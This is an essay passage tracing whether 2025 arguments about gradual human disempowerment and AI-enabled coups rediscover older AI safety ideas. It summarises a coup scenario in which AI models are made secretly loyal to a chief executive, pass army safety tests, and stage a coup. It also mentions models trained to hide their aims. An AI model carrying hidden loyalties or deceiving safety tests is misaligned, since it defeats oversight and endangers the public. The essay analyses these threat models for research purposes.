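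On this view, 2025 brought a good presentation of a known argument. We should then expect the authors to cite their predecessors for central premises, and experienced readers to recognise both the argument and the replies to it. Ryan Greenblatt recognised both when he wrote, in the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, that Christiano and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, had already answered an earlier post that made a similar claim. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* raised another old idea, corrigibility. In the commenter's sense, a corrigible AI works as an extension of its user, so it would strengthen people instead of displacing them.

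The prediction about citations holds for disempowerment but mostly fails for coups. The table supports calling C1 and C2 rediscoveries in the sense that others had stated them first, but nothing in the coup report shows that they came from that earlier writing.

### The case for a new argument

One of the paper's authors was puzzled that Greenblatt thought a reply to "something slightly different" was relevant. The author restated the argument, saying that institutions develop and deploy most AI and already serve people less well than they seem to, so AI aligned with them can still disempower people. Christiano's replies to Critch had assumed that shareholders could simply ask their AI for what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues question whether even a prime minister or chief executive directs an institution this way, since the office usually constrains its holder too.

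Jedlička also treats the gradual scenarios as a new class. If that is right, critics who know the older literature should find something new in them. Davidson is a good test, because he had studied Christiano's story closely and has a rival worry of his own. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) denied that gradual disempowerment was an "important sui generis risk", meaning a distinct kind of risk. He thought the most convincing versions either needed misaligned AI or left a small elite in charge, and he compared one version to Christiano's whimper. But he granted that *Gradual Disempowerment* offered a novel mechanism, in which economic, political and cultural losses reinforce one another and concentrate power even though no elite sets out to seize it.

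He was much less convinced that everyone could lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. The leaders of a few countries and companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them. Davidson guessed that universal disempowerment despite solved alignment, the part of the argument that goes furthest beyond the older texts, was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

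A reply in the LessWrong discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper questions a distinction Kulveit relies on, arguing that when change is slow, grabbing power is hard to separate from growing fast enough to survive. Founding a company, for example, could count as either. This makes the two worries of 2025, gradual disempowerment and concentration of power, look more like parts of one problem, which few of the older texts suggest.

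The coup report has the better claim to novelty in its details, because none of the texts in the table contains the sequence of events it describes. Forethought describes how a secret loyalty could spread. A chief executive replaces most of the company's researchers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. The army then buys robots that run on one of these models, and the robots pass the army's safety tests before carrying out a coup. He might not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

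The report also calculates how many AI workers a plotter could have. It estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ operations per second, and that a human brain performs the equivalent of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between 10²³/10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³/10¹³ = 10 billion workers. Even the lower figure is far more than the number of people most dictators have had to keep loyal in person.

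Another new problem is who interprets the rules that govern AI systems' behavior in unclear cases. If the systems always defer to a committee, the committee could award itself control of the country. Courts have a similar formal role today, but if a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, the army would be unlikely to support it. Forethought points out that an obedient AI wouldn't recognize when a ruling has become absurd. Dafoe asked in 2018 how to keep a government from turning malignant, but he didn't go into this much detail.

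The two papers also differ in their sources, which should be new if the argument is new. The coup report uses political scientists and security experiments that the older AI safety texts rarely mention. The disempowerment paper draws on cultural evolution and the theory of the state as well as on its precursors. Its claim about culture, that harmful ideas could outlive the people they harm, has no close match in the table.

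### Old premises with new evidence

A third explanation is that the premises stayed much the same while the world changed. In 2004, D1 was a conjecture about scanned brains. By early 2025, anyone could ask a chatbot to write a contract or a poem. The forecasts Forethought cites include a September 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superintelligence could be a few thousand days away. C4 had also gained experimental support from the models that researchers trained to hide their aims.

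If changed circumstances explain the attention, people who already accepted the premises should have become more confident as AI improved, and interest should have grown. Critch's higher estimate fits this explanation, as do the bridge works, which appeared in 2023 and 2024, after chatbots had become widely known.

The timing of the later rise fits less well. Kasirzadeh published a similar thesis a year before "Gradual Disempowerment", when AI was already improving quickly, but Collins doesn't list her and calls the later work "the anchor paper". Mowshowitz's earlier attempts also had little success. Better AI alone evidently wasn't enough to make people take up the argument, and a clear statement with a memorable name may have mattered as much. But AI kept improving throughout 2025, so we can't tell how the same paper would have fared in 2019.

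The influence of politics is harder to establish. People may have worried more about coups once they had seen elected leaders test the limits of their power. Mowshowitz mentions that current events illustrate how badly governments can serve people's preferences, and commenters on the post by Kulveit and colleagues argued about whether an American lead in AI would protect democracy better than a Chinese one. These remarks show that readers connected the subject with politics, but not that politics drew them to it. Asking new researchers when and why they chose the topic would test this directly, especially if they were also asked which of the older texts they had read first.
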